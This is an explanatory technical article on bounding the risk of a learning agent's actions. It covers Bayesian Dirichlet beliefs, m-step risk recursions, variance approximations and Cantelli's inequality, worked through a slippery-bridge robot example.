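# Bounding the risk of an agent's actions under Bayesian uncertainty about its environment

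## Risk, belief and action in a partly unknown environment

An agent that learns by acting, such as a robot or a game-playing program, often has to choose an action before it knows how its environment will respond. Bounding the risk of an action means calculating, before the agent takes it, an upper limit on the probability of harm that holds with a stated degree of confidence. Bayesian methods start from a belief, a probability distribution over the environments the agent might be in, which the agent updates with every observation. These methods use the belief to calculate an upper bound on the risk of each available action, and an action filter blocks any action whose bound exceeds a chosen threshold. Most research on such bounds comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn from the results of their own actions.

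Researchers in reinforcement learning have mostly judged an agent by how it behaves after training. Many standard guarantees even assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, accept this approach for virtual environments, which can always be restarted, but not for expensive machines or robots that work near people.

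One test case illustrates the problem. A robot has to cross a slippery bridge and is standing on a square next to the drop. It can step in any of four directions or stay where it is, but it sometimes slips and ends up with one of the other four outcomes. In the simulation, the intended move succeeds 96% of the time and each slip has a probability of 1%, but the robot does not know these figures. If slips are rare, walking along the edge is a reasonable way to get across. If four moves in five go astray, the robot is likely to fall soon. It has to choose a move before it knows how often it slips, and moving to find out could make it fall.

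### The environment and its unsafe states

The usual model of such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state s and action a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) for every next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Most versions add a reward for each state and action, which the agent tries to accumulate. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each action. The bridge is an MDP with five actions and 400 states, one for each square of a 20 by 20 grid. The unsafe states are the squares of the drop.

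Classifying every state as either safe or unsafe is a simplification. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that a robot that knocks over a vase has made things worse without causing a catastrophe, and they define catastrophe by degree. Their scale runs from the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent down to the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. With a list of unsafe states, whoever draws up the list decides whether a broken vase counts as unsafe, and a bound on the probability of entering an unsafe state does not indicate how bad that state would be.

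### Chance and ignorance

The robot cannot predict its next step for two reasons. Even if it knew the true figures, it could not tell whether this particular step would be a slip, because the environment involves chance. This is often called aleatoric uncertainty. The robot also does not know the figures because it lacks data, which is epistemic uncertainty. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) separates the two by whether further information reduces them, as it does for epistemic uncertainty but not for aleatoric uncertainty.

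Suppose the robot knows that one bridge makes it slip on 10% of its steps. A second bridge either never makes it slip or does so on 20% of its steps, and the robot considers these equally likely. The probability of a slip on the next step is 10% on both bridges. If the robot takes ten steps on the first bridge without slipping, the probability of a slip on the eleventh is still 10%. Ten such steps on the second bridge raise the probability that it is harmless from 50% to about 90%, which lowers the probability of a slip on the next step from 10% to about 2%.

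The unknown slip rate in this example is drawn once and then stays fixed. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, call such transition probabilities static, and call those that take a new random value at every step resampled. The distinction matters when predicting more than one step ahead. If the uncertain bridge's slip rate were redrawn before each step, the chance of ten steps without a slip would be 35%, the same as on the bridge with the known rate. With a single draw it is 55%, because there is a 50% chance that the slip rate is zero. An agent that replaces the unknown rate with its average at the outset therefore estimates the risk of the next step correctly but may misestimate the risk over the next ten.

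A belief covers the epistemic part of the uncertainty. It is called the prior before any data arrive and the posterior afterwards. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each candidate environment by the probability that environment gave to the agent's observations, then rescaling so that the total is 1. The designer usually supplies the prior, though authors commonly describe it as the agent's own initial uncertainty. Marklund and colleagues prefer to read it as the designer's uncertainty, which includes both facts the designer does not know and facts the designer could have written down, given enough time, but has not. This reading seems more candid for risk bounds, because if a robot starts out confident that a bridge is dry, that confidence came from a person.

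### A belief made of counts

For an environment with a modest number of separate states, the standard belief is a Dirichlet distribution for each pair of state and action. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1, which is what the next-state probabilities of one state and one action are. It has one positive parameter αⱼ for each possible next state j, and it gives the list (p₁, …, p_N) a density proportional to

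p₁^(α₁ − 1) × p₂^(α₂ − 1) × … × p_N^(α_N − 1).

This form means that learning takes very little computation. Suppose the robot takes the action and lands in state k. Given the list, the probability of that observation is pₖ, so Bayes' rule multiplies the density by pₖ. This raises the exponent of pₖ by 1 and changes nothing else, so the posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with αₖ + 1 in place of αₖ. Because each observation adds 1 to one parameter, the parameters are called counts. Each is a prior weight plus the number of observed transitions to that state.

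With α₀ for the sum of the counts, the average value of pⱼ under the belief is

mean of pⱼ = αⱼ / α₀,

and the spread around it follows from

variance of pⱼ = αⱼ (α₀ − αⱼ) / (α₀² (α₀ + 1)),

covariance of pⱼ and pₖ = −αⱼ αₖ / (α₀² (α₀ + 1)) for two different states.

The covariance is negative because the probabilities sum to 1, so if one is higher than expected, the others must be lower on average. The variance also equals mean × (1 − mean) / (α₀ + 1). Each observation raises α₀ by 1, so after n observations the variance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and the standard deviation in proportion to 1/√n.

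Mitta and colleagues gave their robot three different priors for a move with five possible next states. In the table, the first count is for the intended square and the other four are for the slips.

| Prior counts | Mean chance of the intended move | Mean chance of one particular slip | Standard deviation of that slip's chance | Mean after seeing that slip once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 20% | 20% | 16.3 points | 33.3% |
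| (12, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 75% | 6.25% | 5.9 points | 11.8% |
| (96, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 96% | 1% | 1.0 points | 2.0% |

The prior with all counts at 1 spreads its weight evenly over all possible lists of probabilities. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes it as a common choice when there is no prior knowledge. But it is far from neutral about the bridge, because it gives a robot stepping away from the edge a one-in-five chance of going over it. The prior with a count of 96 has the true probabilities as its means. The prior with a count of 12 is more cautious than it needs to be, overestimating the chance of going over the edge by a factor of about six on average.

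Prior weights work like imaginary data. A robot that starts with five 1s and makes the same move eleven times without a slip has the belief (12, 1, 1, 1, 1), and after 95 clean moves it has (96, 1, 1, 1, 1). On the real bridge, the probability of 95 clean moves in a row is about 2%, so a robot learning from scratch would normally need more than 95 moves to get down to 1%.

It would also have to do this 2,000 times, once for each combination of square and action. Researchers commonly treat the uncertainties about different parameters as independent, according to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015). Independence keeps the arithmetic easy, but it means that the robot learns nothing about one square from a hundred safe steps on the square beside it. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object that this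 is unsafe, because an agent that can learn about an action only by taking it cannot find out in advance which actions to avoid. They therefore allow beliefs in which what happens in one state is evidence about others.

The list of possible next states also matters. In *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration*, an early use of Dirichlet beliefs over MDPs, Dearden and colleagues (1999) observed that in most MDPs only a few states can follow a given action, but a Dirichlet prior over a large state space may need many examples to learn that the rest are very unlikely. If the bridge robot had put a count of 1 on all 400 squares instead of the five within reach, it would give the intended square a probability of only 101/500, about 20%, even after 100 clean moves. Nearly all of the remaining probability would be on squares it cannot reach in one step.

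Counting transitions is still the usual method for discrete environments. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses counts for discrete environments and a set of neural networks for continuous ones, where it is impossible to count every transition. Some other methods replace the table of transitions and assign probabilities to theories, which are complete hypotheses about how observations and harm arise.

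### The risk of an action over m steps

A step that is harmless in itself may leave the robot somewhere precarious, so beliefs about single moves are not enough to judge danger. Mitta and colleagues therefore define the risk of an action as the probability of entering an unsafe state within m steps of taking it. The agent estimates this probability by working backwards from the end of the m-step horizon.

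With no steps left, a state has risk 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is not:

ρ̄₀(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, otherwise 0.

With n + 1 steps left, the estimated risk of taking action a in a safe state is the average of the risks of the next states, weighted by their mean probabilities P̄ under the belief:

ρ̄ₙ₊₁(s, a) = the sum over s′ of P̄(s′ | s, a) × ρ̄ₙ(s′).

The risk of a safe state is the risk of the action that looks safest there:

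ρ̄ₙ(s) = the minimum over a of ρ̄ₙ(s, a).

Unsafe states keep the value 1 throughout, so a fall counts even if the robot could climb out again. After m rounds, this gives ρ̄ₘ(s, a), a risk estimate for each action open to the robot now. The same scheme gives the true m-step risk ρ when the true transition probabilities replace the means. This true risk still depends on the agent's beliefs, because after the first action the agent takes the actions it believes to be safest, even when it is mistaken. The true risk of an action can therefore be higher than the lowest risk a perfectly informed robot could achieve after the same first move.

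Taking the minimum avoids a circular definition of risk. The danger of a step depends on what the robot does next, which in turn depends on its estimates of danger, because the filter uses them to decide what the robot may do. Taking the minimum fixes the later actions in advance by assuming that they are as safe as the robot can make them, which has some intuitive appeal. Mitta and colleagues compare this to a person learning to fly a model helicopter, who tries something slightly new and then lands, extending the new part a little further each time. Before each attempt, the pilot wants to know the danger of the new manoeuvre followed by an immediate retreat.

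Assuming that the robot will retreat underestimates the risk if it doesn't. With the true probabilities of the bridge and a horizon of three steps, a step along the edge has a risk of about 2.0% if the robot then moves away from the drop. If it keeps walking along the edge, the probability of a fall within the three steps is about 2.9%. A filter that uses the lower figure at every step can approve each step of a walk without ever calculating the risk of the whole walk.

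The recursion's second simplification is to keep the belief fixed while looking ahead, although a real robot would learn from its first step and could use that to choose the second. In the full Bayesian treatment, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, the agent accounts for future learning by planning over combinations of a state and a set of counts. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues show why this is rarely practical. If any state can follow any other, the number of combinations reachable after t steps is the number of states to the power t. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, describe the alternative of fixing the belief during planning and solving the resulting "mean MDP", which they call simple yet effective. They use it with an agent that earns a bonus for visiting places it is unsure about, whereas for a risk bound that uncertainty counts against going there.

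The robot has no map of every danger, so m is also limited by how far it can see. Mitta and colleagues assume that the agent can see every state it could reach within O steps, called the observation boundary, and can tell which of them are unsafe. On the bridge, O is 2. The recursion assigns risk 1 only to states that the robot has seen to be unsafe, so it treats an unseen drop as safe. If a robot two squares from the edge could see only one square ahead, its two-step risk for walking towards the drop would be exactly 0, whatever its belief about slipping. Keeping m no larger than O prevents this mistake, assuming that sight is perfect within the boundary. Mitta and colleagues note that if the sensors are unreliable, one could replace the 0 or 1 for each state with a probability.

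### A two-step case by hand

Suppose the robot is on an edge square, with the drop on one side and an inner square that doesn't border the drop on the other. The squares in front of and behind the robot are also edge squares. Let m be 2 and let the prior be (12, 1, 1, 1, 1), so that an intended move succeeds with probability 75% and each slip has probability 6.25%.

After the first step, when one step remains, the inner square has risk 0 because no single move from it reaches the drop. From any edge square, the safest actions are those not aimed at the drop, and with each of them the agent has a 6.25% probability of slipping over the side. The drop itself has risk 1.

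Now consider stepping away from the drop. With probability 75% the robot reaches the inner square, which adds nothing. With probability 6.25% it slips straight into the drop, which adds 6.25%. The three other slips leave it on an edge square, and together they add 3 × 6.25% × 6.25%, or about 1.2%. The two-step risk is 7.4%. Had the robot stayed put or walked along the edge, it would be on an edge square after the first step with probability 87.5%, and the sum would be 6.25% + 87.5% × 6.25%, or 11.7%. The same arithmetic for all three priors gives these figures:

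| First action | Prior (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | Prior (12, 1, 1, 1, 1) | Prior (96, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step away from the drop | 32% | 7.4% | 1.03% |
| Stay, or walk along the edge | 32% | 11.7% | 1.98% |
| Step towards the drop | 32% | 76.2% | 96.0% |

Since the means of the last prior are the true probabilities, its column also gives the true risks. A robot with the uninformative prior estimates the same risk for stepping back and for stepping off the bridge, because it has no information yet about which action leads where. A risk estimate can keep an agent away from danger only if the agent already knows something about what its actions do.

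### Safety as being able to return

Bayesian methods for acting in a partly unknown environment were first developed to make learning efficient, and were only later used for safety. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace the idea of explicitly representing uncertainty about a system's parameters to work on "dual control" in control engineering, beginning with Feldbaum in 1961. Dearden and colleagues used Dirichlet beliefs over MDPs in 1999, and Duff set out the Bayes-adaptive MDP in 2002.

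In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel used the agent's belief to define safety without a list of unsafe states. They called a policy safe at level δ if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can return to its starting state with probability at least δ. A policy that sends a rover into a crater it can never leave fails this test, even if nothing in the crater would damage the rover. An m-step risk would not include entering the crater unless someone had marked the crater as unsafe.

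They also required a single return policy to work in every environment the agent considers possible. In one of their examples, two candidate environments are equally likely, and each has a different way back. An agent that sets out is certain that a return route exists but doesn't know which one it is, so they count the trip as unsafe.

Average transition probabilities are not enough to determine whether a policy is safe, because they treat a fixed unknown as if it were resampled at every step. In another example, a door is either permanently locked or always open, with equal probability. In the averaged environment, each attempt to open the door has a 50% chance of success, so an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get through eventually. In the real environment, there is a 50% chance that it never gets through.

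Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel instead imposed a stricter condition that they could compute, using the averaged environment but subtracting a penalty that grows with the uncertainty about each transition. They simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on a model of a 2 km by 1 km stretch of Mars. With ordinary exploration, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Under the stricter condition, it removed more than twice as much uncertainty about the terrain with δ at 0.98, and about eleven times as much with δ at 0.70. A constraint on the averaged environment without the penalty did as badly as no constraint, even with δ at 0.98.

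Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) still use this condition in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*. Their agent may enter a state only if the state is safe with high probability, can be reached from states already certified, and allows the agent to return to them. They too tested the method on Martian terrain data.

### How much risk, and how sure

Moldovan and Abbeel's δ is a single probability, averaged over both the chance outcomes within each environment and the possible environments. A 2% probability of failure may therefore mean a small risk in every possible environment or certain failure in one environment out of fifty. Methods that bound the risk of an action use two numbers to distinguish these cases. The risk threshold Φmax is the highest risk bound at which the agent may take an action. The confidence level C is the probability with which the bound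 must hold, given the agent's uncertainty about its environment. Murali and colleagues similarly use one number for the level of safety that a state must reach and another for the probability that the whole guarantee fails.

The edge square shows how the two differ. For a single step away from the drop under the prior (12, 1, 1, 1, 1), the mean risk is 6.25%, averaged over many possible slip rates. For a Dirichlet belief with these counts, the probability that the rate is at most x is 1 − (1 − x)¹⁵. The rate is therefore at most 10% with probability about 79%, and at most about 18% with probability 95%. If Φmax is 10%, the robot may take the step when C is 75%, but the filter blocks it when C is 95%, even though the belief, the action and the acceptable risk are the same.

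The designer has to choose both C and Φmax, because neither follows from the data. As observations accumulate, the belief narrows, the bounds for 75% and 95% confidence converge, and the choice of C matters less. Φmax remains important because more data doesn't reduce the risk itself. A robot that has made this move ten thousand times, and fallen off the bridge on a hundred of them, can be 95% sure that the risk is below about 1.2%, but the designer still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

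The formula above gives the bound directly for one slip from one square. Over two or more steps, the risk is a sum of products of many unknown probabilities, and its distribution under the belief has no such simple form.

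## Approximating the mean and variance of an action's risk

Mitta and colleagues therefore approximate the mean and variance of that distribution. Their approximations rely on the risk being a polynomial in the unknown transition probabilities once the agent has decided which later actions it would take.

### The risk as a polynomial

Suppose the robot on the edge square steps away from the drop, with a horizon of two steps. Let d be the unknown probability that this move sends it into the drop, c the probability that it stays where it is, and f and b the probabilities that it slips to the edge square in front or behind. If it is still on an edge square after the first step, assume that it steps away from the drop again. From the square in front, the second move ends in the drop with probability d′, and from the square behind with probability d″. The robot can fall in four ways, and the risk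 is the sum of their probabilities:

g = d + c × d + f × d′ + b × d″.

Each term in g is a product of the probabilities along one path into the drop. A path has at most m steps, so g is a polynomial of degree at most m. The minimum in the backward recursion does not change this, because the agent chooses its later actions beforehand, using the mean probabilities.

The polynomial gives the true risk ρ when its inputs are the true transition probabilities, and the estimate ρ̄ when its inputs are their means. When the transition probabilities are uncertain, so is the risk, and a belief about them determines a belief about the risk.

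Writing the polynomial out is rarely practical because, with five possible next states, the number of paths can grow fivefold with every step. Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein (2017), in *Parametric Markov Chains*, studied the related problem of reaching a target with no time limit, where the probability is a quotient of two polynomials. They give an example in which the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of states. The recursion avoids this by computing the value of g without listing its terms.

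### A straight line in place of the polynomial

Mitta and colleagues replace g with a straight-line approximation around the means, known as a first-order Taylor expansion. With p for the uncertain probabilities and p̄ for their means,

g(p) ≈ g(p̄) + the sum over all transitions of (slope of g in that transition) × (p − p̄).

The slopes are the partial derivatives of g at p̄, which together form its gradient. On average p − p̄ is zero, so the approximate mean of the risk is g(p̄), which the recursion has already computed. This is called a plug-in mean.

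The approximate variance, V̄, is the average square of the remaining sum. Squaring it produces a term for every two transitions, namely the product of their slopes and their covariance. In matrix form this is gradient × covariance matrix × gradient. The agent's beliefs about different state-action pairs are independent, so the covariance is zero unless both transitions belong to the same pair. That leaves

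V̄ = the sum over state-action pairs of [the sum over next states j and k of slopeⱼ × slopeₖ × Cov(pⱼ, pₖ)].

For Dirichlet counts the bracket simplifies to

[the sum over j of p̄ⱼ × slopeⱼ² − (the sum over j of p̄ⱼ × slopeⱼ)²] / (α₀ + 1).

The numerator is the variance of the slope when the next state is drawn from the mean probabilities. A pair therefore adds a lot to V̄ if its possible outcomes differ greatly in danger and the agent has few counts for it. A pair the agent is unlikely to reach adds little, because the probability of reaching it multiplies each of its slopes.

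For the step away from the drop under the prior (12, 1, 1, 1, 1), the slope is 1.0625 for the slip into the drop, 0.0625 for each of the other three slips and 0 for the intended move. The first pair contributes 0.00383 to the variance, and the pairs on the two neighbouring squares add only 0.00003. The standard deviation is thus about 6.2 percentage points, around a mean of 7.4%. This polynomial is short enough to work out exactly as well:

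| Prior counts | Approximate mean | Exact mean | Approximate standard deviation | Exact standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 32.0% | 31.3% | 18.0 points | 17.9 points |
| (12, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 7.42% | 7.40% | 6.2 points | 6.2 points |
| (96, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.03% | 1.03% | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |

The approximation is very accurate here, even with no data, because most of the risk comes from a single slip and g is already close to a straight line.

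### Dangers that take two slips

If the robot is instead on the inner square, one step further from the drop, it can fall within two steps only by slipping onto the edge square and then slipping off it, so the risk is the product x × y. Under the prior with all counts at 1, x and y each have the distribution Beta(1, 4), because a Dirichlet belief gives this distribution to the probability of a next state with a count of 1 when the other counts add up to 4. Each has mean 0.2 and variance 0.02667.

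The mean risk is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The slope in x is the mean of y, and the slope in y is the mean of x, so

approximate variance = 0.2² × 0.02667 + 0.2² × 0.02667 = 0.00213.

For the exact variance, the mean of x² is 0.02667 + 0.2² = 0.06667, and the same holds for y². Hence

exact variance = 0.06667² − 0.04² = 0.00284.

The approximation misses 25% of the variance. The missing part is Var(x) × Var(y), which accounts for the possibility that both slips are more likely than the robot thinks. If a fall requires three independent slips, each with the same belief, the approximate variance is 0.000128 and the exact variance is 0.000232, so the approximation misses 45%.

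When no path uses the same state-action pair twice, V̄ is either exact or too low. It adds up the effect of being wrong about each pair separately but leaves out the effect of being wrong about several at once, which can only add to the variance. For a safety method, underestimating the variance is worse than overestimating it.

More safe experience does not reduce the share of the variance that the approximation misses. If the robot makes only intended moves, the counts for the two slips, one of which is a fall, stay at 1. The missing share then rises from 25% to 31% under the prior (12, 1, 1, 1, 1) and to 33% under (96, 1, 1, 1, 1), although the variance itself becomes much smaller. For rare slips with counts a and b, the missing share is roughly 1/(1 + a + b), so it shrinks only as the robot slips.

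### When the same hazard comes up twice

The plug-in mean is exact if no state-action pair recurs along a path, because each term of g is then a product of independent quantities, and the mean of such a product is the product of the means. The inner square's 4% therefore needs no correction.

Recurrence breaks the rule. Imagine a ledge on which the robot either falls, with unknown probability p, or stays put. Over two steps the risk is 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². The average of p² is p̄² + Var(p), so

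exact mean = 2p̄ − p̄² − Var(p).

The plug-in mean omits the last term and is too high by exactly the variance of the hazard. With the belief Beta(1, 4), it gives 36% instead of the true mean of 33.3%. A robot that survives its first step on the ledge has some evidence that the ledge is not very slippery, and the plug-in calculation does not account for this. The term c × d for the edge square has the same effect on a smaller scale, which explains the gap between 32.0% and 31.3% in the table.

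The plug-in mean can underestimate the mean risk. Suppose a square sends the robot onto a crumbling ledge with unknown probability p and otherwise to safety. From the ledge, the robot falls with a known probability of one half and otherwise returns to the square. Over four steps the risk is p/2 + p²/4, and the plug-in mean is too low by a quarter of the variance of p. With a Beta(1, 4) distribution for p, it gives 11.0% instead of 11.7%. The error arises because the robot only returns to the square if it landed on the ledge the first time, which is evidence that p is high, and the plug-in mean ignores this evidence.

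### The convergence theorem

Mitta and colleagues justify their approximations with a result about the long run. If the agent visits every reachable state-action pair infinitely often, then

(ρ̄ − ρ) / √V̄ tends in distribution to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

In other words, with enough data the estimate approaches the true risk, and √V̄ correctly measures the typical size of the remaining error.

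The proof assumes that the agent has observed exactly n independent transitions from every state-action pair. By the central limit theorem, the observed frequencies are then nearly normal around the true probabilities, with errors of order 1/√n. The delta method is the standard way to extend this result to a smooth function of the frequencies. Since g is nearly linear over small distances, its value at the observed frequencies is also nearly normal around the true risk. Its variance is close to τ²/n, where τ² is again gradient × covariance × gradient, but with the covariance of a single transition.

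The agent uses posterior means instead of raw frequencies, but the mean (αⱼ + observed transitions to j) / (α₀ + n) differs from the frequency by only about 1/n, which is negligible beside an error of order 1/√n. Posterior means can therefore replace frequencies by Slutsky's theorem, which states that a limiting distribution stays the same if one adds a quantity that tends to 0 or multiplies by one that tends to 1. As n grows, n × V̄ tends to τ², so the theorem also lets √V̄ replace τ/√n.

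The condition on visits is hard to reconcile with the method's purpose, because the agent collects no further data on an action that the filter keeps blocking. If an unlucky early slip makes a safe action look dangerous, the theorem does not ensure that the estimate will ever be corrected. The result applies most directly to the actions that the filter allows and the states they lead to.

The proof given here also assumes equal sample sizes, but a robot may cross one square a thousand times and its neighbour twice. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) considered this kind of proof for a closely related problem in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*. They found that it worked when all sample sizes were identical, but that different sampling rates would require "extensive additional derivation". The theorem may well hold for unequal sample sizes, but the proof given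 here does not include that derivation. A learning agent's sample sizes also depend on what it has observed, since it returns to places where it has had good outcomes.

The proof also needs the true risk to lie strictly between 0 and 1, since otherwise τ² may be zero. Mitta and colleagues exclude the other cases because an agent facing certain safety or certain disaster has no risk to manage. The agent does not know that it is in such a case, but the exclusion seems harmless for a perfectly safe move. Ma and Lee prove that the total variance of a Dirichlet belief about the next state shrinks at least as fast as 1/n but no faster than 1/n². It shrinks like 1/n² if every observation gives the same result. The estimated risk and its standard deviation then both fall like 1/n, so the agent still learns that the move is safe, though the error does not approach a normal distribution.

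The approximation can also fail when several actions are equally safe. The proof treats g as one fixed polynomial, but the agent chooses its later actions from the data, and the polynomial changes whenever a different action looks safest. If one action is safer than the rest, the agent's choice eventually stops changing. But on the bridge's edge squares, four actions have the same 1% risk of a fall. The agent favours whichever has the lowest estimated risk, and the lowest of four equally precise, nearly normal estimates is on average one standard deviation below the true value. For a two-step walk along the edge, the average of (ρ̄ − ρ) / √V̄ then tends to about −0.7 instead of 0, even if the agent samples all four actions equally often.

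Mannor and colleagues describe the same effect with two actions whose rewards both average zero. The higher of the two estimated rewards is positive on average, so choosing a policy and evaluating it on the same data gives an estimate that is too optimistic. They suggest choosing the policy on one half of the data and evaluating it on the other. This is reasonable for a company with millions of records, but less so for a robot with only a few observations.

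Finally, the theorem describes a limit but not how quickly the agent approaches it. With the counts (96, 1, 1, 1, 1), the standard deviation of the probability of one slip is about as large as its mean. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would put 16% of its weight below zero, so even a belief worth a hundred observations is far from normal when the hazard is rare. The theorem is weakest at the start of learning, when the agent most needs a reliable estimate of danger.

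### Correcting the mean

Before anyone applied such approximations to safety, Mannor and colleagues studied their errors in estimating the value of a state, which is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted. An m-step risk is a simple kind of value, with a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state, no discount and a fixed number of steps.

They extended the expansion to second order, which adds a correction to the mean. On the two-step ledge, a second-order term gives exactly the missing −Var(p). They also allowed a different sample size for each state-action pair, with an error term that depends on the least sampled pair the policy uses. But like V̄, their variance formula keeps only terms that shrink like 1/n. The product Var(x) × Var(y) shrinks like 1/n², so the formula would still miss the 25% on the inner square.

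To see how much these errors matter, they used the records of a mail-order company with 1.72 million customers, whom they sorted into 64 states by how recently and how often each had bought and how much each had spent. They split the data into 250 parts of about 657,000 observations each and estimated the value of a customer from each part. The 250 estimates averaged $28.65, compared with $28.54 from the full data, so the bias was negligible, but their standard deviation was $0.97.

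In a further test with larger samples, the bias was 0.42% of the value and the standard deviation 3.33% when the company discounted the future by 2% per mailing period. With a discount of only 0.4%, which gives the distant future more weight, they were 2.38% and 5.26%. Mannor and colleagues proved that the standard deviation increasingly outweighs the bias as data accumulate, provided that no pair has far fewer samples than the others. The standard deviation is also larger in the ledge example, where there is hardly any data. The plug-in mean is off by 2.7 points there, while the exact standard deviation is about 24 points. Errors in the variance therefore seem to matter more for a risk bound.

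Mannor and colleagues treated any transition absent from the data as impossible, which would be dangerous in a robot. A robot that had never fallen would estimate its risk of falling as exactly zero, with no uncertainty. Positive Dirichlet counts prevent this. Mannor and colleagues also derived a Bayesian version of their formulas, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues restate for the posterior mean and second moment. This version is still an expansion around the mean, and Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, point out that a method built on such a second-order expansion has to assume that little posterior uncertainty is left.

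### Variance recursions

Another line of work calculates the variance step by step, much as the backward recursion calculates the mean. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a recursion that gives an upper bound on the posterior variance of a value. Zhou and colleagues tightened the bound in 2020, and *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) gave a recursion for the exact variance under the same assumptions.

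Applied to risk, with a fixed action a in each state, the exact recursion is

Uₙ₊₁(s) = uₙ₊₁(s) + the sum over s′ of P̄(s′ | s, a) × Uₙ(s′).

Here Uₙ(s) is the variance of the n-step risk from state s, and u is the local contribution of the current step. The term u equals the variance of the mean future risk when the next state is drawn from the mean probabilities, minus the average, over the belief, of the variance of the future risk within each possible environment. The subtraction removes the variance due to chance. Zhou and colleagues used a larger local term that does not fully remove this variance, so they obtained an upper bound.

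The inner square, with all counts at 1, shows the difference:

| Method | Variance of the two-step risk | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| First-order approximation (Mitta and colleagues) | 0.00213 | 4.6 points |
| Exact recursion (Luis and colleagues) | 0.00284 | 5.3 points |
| Exact recursion with negative local terms set to zero | 0.00533 | 7.3 points |
| Upper bound (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.00640 | 8.0 points |

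The third row is there because the local term can be negative, as it is on the inner square. When the assumptions fail, negative terms can add up to a negative variance, so Luis and colleagues replace them with zero in practice. They prove that the resulting estimate lies between the exact variance and the older upper bound. In their small example, the older bound was about 36% too high.

The tighter variance estimate was meant for an agent that seeks out uncertainty, because an inflated variance sends such an agent to places where it has little to learn. For a risk bound, underestimating the variance is worse, because the filter may let a dangerous action through, while an overestimate makes it block some acceptable ones. The older upper bound therefore has some appeal here, although on the inner square it is more than twice the true variance.

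All these recursions assume that the beliefs about different states are independent and that the agent never visits a state twice in one episode. Luis and colleagues call the second assumption unrestrictive because one can add the time step to the state, so that the same square at two times counts as two states. But the robot's chance of slipping there is the same unknown number both times, so treating the beliefs about the two states as independent is equivalent to redrawing that number at every step.

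On the two-step ledge with belief Beta(1, 4), the exact variance is 0.0556. The exact recursion treats the two visits as independent copies and gives 0.0348, which is 37% too low. The first-order formula gives 0.0683 because it adds the slopes from both visits before squaring the sum. This is too high, which is the safer error. The exact recursion corrects the first-order formula's error when a danger requires several different slips, but it can introduce a new error when the same hazard recurs.

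Luis and colleagues tested their recursion in a seven-room grid where the agent could move in circles, and it lost less reward than the methods they compared it with. This result supports using the recursion to guide exploration, but it is weak evidence about whether the variances were accurate. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) adapts the recursion to neural networks, with a single setting that makes the agent seek or avoid uncertainty. The recursion is an approximation for neural networks because they share what they learn across states, which also breaks the independence assumption.

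### Sampling whole environments

Valdettaro and Faisal draw complete sets of transition probabilities from the Dirichlet posterior, solve each resulting environment exactly for a fixed policy, and take the mean and variance of the results. This avoids both the expansion and the recursion for the variance. Their environments have up to about a thousand states and include a model of treatment decisions in intensive care. The computation for each draw grows with the cube of the number of states. For an m-step risk, each draw needs only another pass of the backward recursion over nearby squares, with the later actions held fixed.

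Within one draw the ledge is equally slippery at every step, so sampling handles recurring hazards and dangers that take several slips without special treatment. The remaining error is sampling error. On the inner square, a thousand draws give the variance to within about 11%, and ten thousand to within about 3.5%, and the estimate may be too high or too low. The agent would have to repeat the calculation for each available action before every move, whereas the first-order formula needs only one set of slopes per action. For a short horizon and a handful of actions, a few thousand draws should be feasible on ordinary hardware. Mitta and colleagues do not report a comparison with sampling.

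## Turning a belief about risk into an upper bound

A mean and a variance describe a belief about risk, but an action filter needs a single number to compare with its threshold. Mitta and colleagues get that number from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution's probability can lie far above its mean.

### Cantelli's inequality

Let Z be the unknown risk minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation, so that Z has mean 0 and variance 1. For any positive v,

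P(Z ≥ v) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²).

Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022) give a one-line proof in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*. Whenever Z ≥ v, the ratio (1 + vZ)/(1 + v²) is at least 1, and so is its square. The square is never negative, so its average is at least the probability that Z ≥ v. Because Z has mean 0 and Z² has mean 1, that average is (1 + v²)/(1 + v²)², which simplifies to 1/(1 + v²).

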